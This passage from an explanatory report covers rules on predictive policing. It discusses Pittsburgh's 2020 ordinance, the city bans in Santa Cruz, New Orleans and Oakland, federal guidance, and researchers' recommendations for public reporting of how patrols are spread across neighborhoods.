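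The workshop participants, who work on racial bias, drew roughly the same line as the EU between predicting places and predicting people. Unlike the EU, they wanted rigorous checks on predictions about places. The workshop doesn't show what the public thinks, since half of the participants worked for the police and the organizers recruited mainly through the race action plan's networks.

### American cities

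Under an ordinance that Pittsburgh's city council passed in 2020, police must get the council's approval before buying new predictive policing or facial recognition software, according to Davidson in *Mayor Peduto to sign legislation restricting facial recognition in Pittsburgh*. The council could refuse approval unless the police agreed to publish dispersion figures, but Davidson mentions no requirement that it ask for them.

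According to PublicSource, the ordinance covers the use of predictive policing, not only its purchase. A rule limited to purchases might not have applied to the earlier program that caused the controversy, because Carnegie Mellon University supplied the forecasts and a foundation paid for the study. The ordinance still lets police use systems run by other law enforcement agencies, such as Pennsylvania's justice network.

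Councilman Ricky Burgess, who opposes predictive policing, voted for the ordinance but called it "window dressing" because it made no substantive changes. His criticism was reasonable, since the police had already stopped using the algorithm. Supporters of the ordinance described it as a first step that the council could improve later.

Santa Cruz, California, went further and banned predictive policing in June 2020, and New Orleans and Oakland followed within about seven months. A ban removes the software, but police still have to decide where to patrol. Depending on how the ordinance defines prediction, a commander could still use a simple count of last year's crimes, which in Pittsburgh's tests picked nearly the same places every week. A city with a ban could therefore still have very concentrated patrols and no rule requiring anyone to check for them.

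Federal rules don't require city police departments to check for over-concentration. In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI and assess its effects before using it, but this covers only the agencies' own systems.

### What the Pittsburgh researchers recommend

Fitzpatrick and colleagues recommend much more than any of these rules requires. They think an impartial organization, independent of the police, should ideally measure the effects of any predictive policing program that a department uses. It should report regularly to the mayor's office, the public, and the police, who could use the reports to improve the program.

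The reports could break down arrests, use of force, contacts with residents and crime victimization by neighborhood and demographic group. Fitzpatrick and colleagues want separate counts of all arrests and of arrests that officers make while on hot-spot patrol. The count of all arrests would show indirect effects, such as a rise in arrests by other officers in an area where hot-spot officers made almost none. It is also more useful for comparing groups, because the four arrests during Pittsburgh's patrols are too few to break down by neighborhood or race.

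They also encourage departments to keep counting the patrols each hot spot receives every week. Nearly all the dispersion measures are calculated from these counts. In a program the size of Pittsburgh's, with 36 hot spots a week, the counts would fill a table of 1,872 rows a year. If the table identified each cell, anyone could use it to calculate the footprint, the selection entropy and the highest share of weeks for any one cell. A department worried that offenders would learn the patrol schedule could publish the table a few months late.

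Fitzpatrick and colleagues advise departments to test their prediction models regularly for accuracy, geographic dispersion and the kinds of neighborhoods they select. Ideally, both technical analysts and police officers with local knowledge would do the testing. They don't ask for outside testers in this recommendation, so a department could follow it without disclosing its entropy scores.

They also don't set a minimum level of dispersion. A single legal minimum would be hard to write, because entropy scores from different cities aren't comparable and departments can inflate their own scores. A duty to publish patrol counts would avoid both problems, though someone would still have to decide when patrols are too concentrated.

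The Pittsburgh program did not meet this standard. The police department's own analysts counted the arrests, and the results appeared in a research paper after the program had ended, not in regular public reports. The Los Angeles Inspector General's public review came closer, but its GPS analysis covered a single month and did not break down visits by the race of nearby residents.
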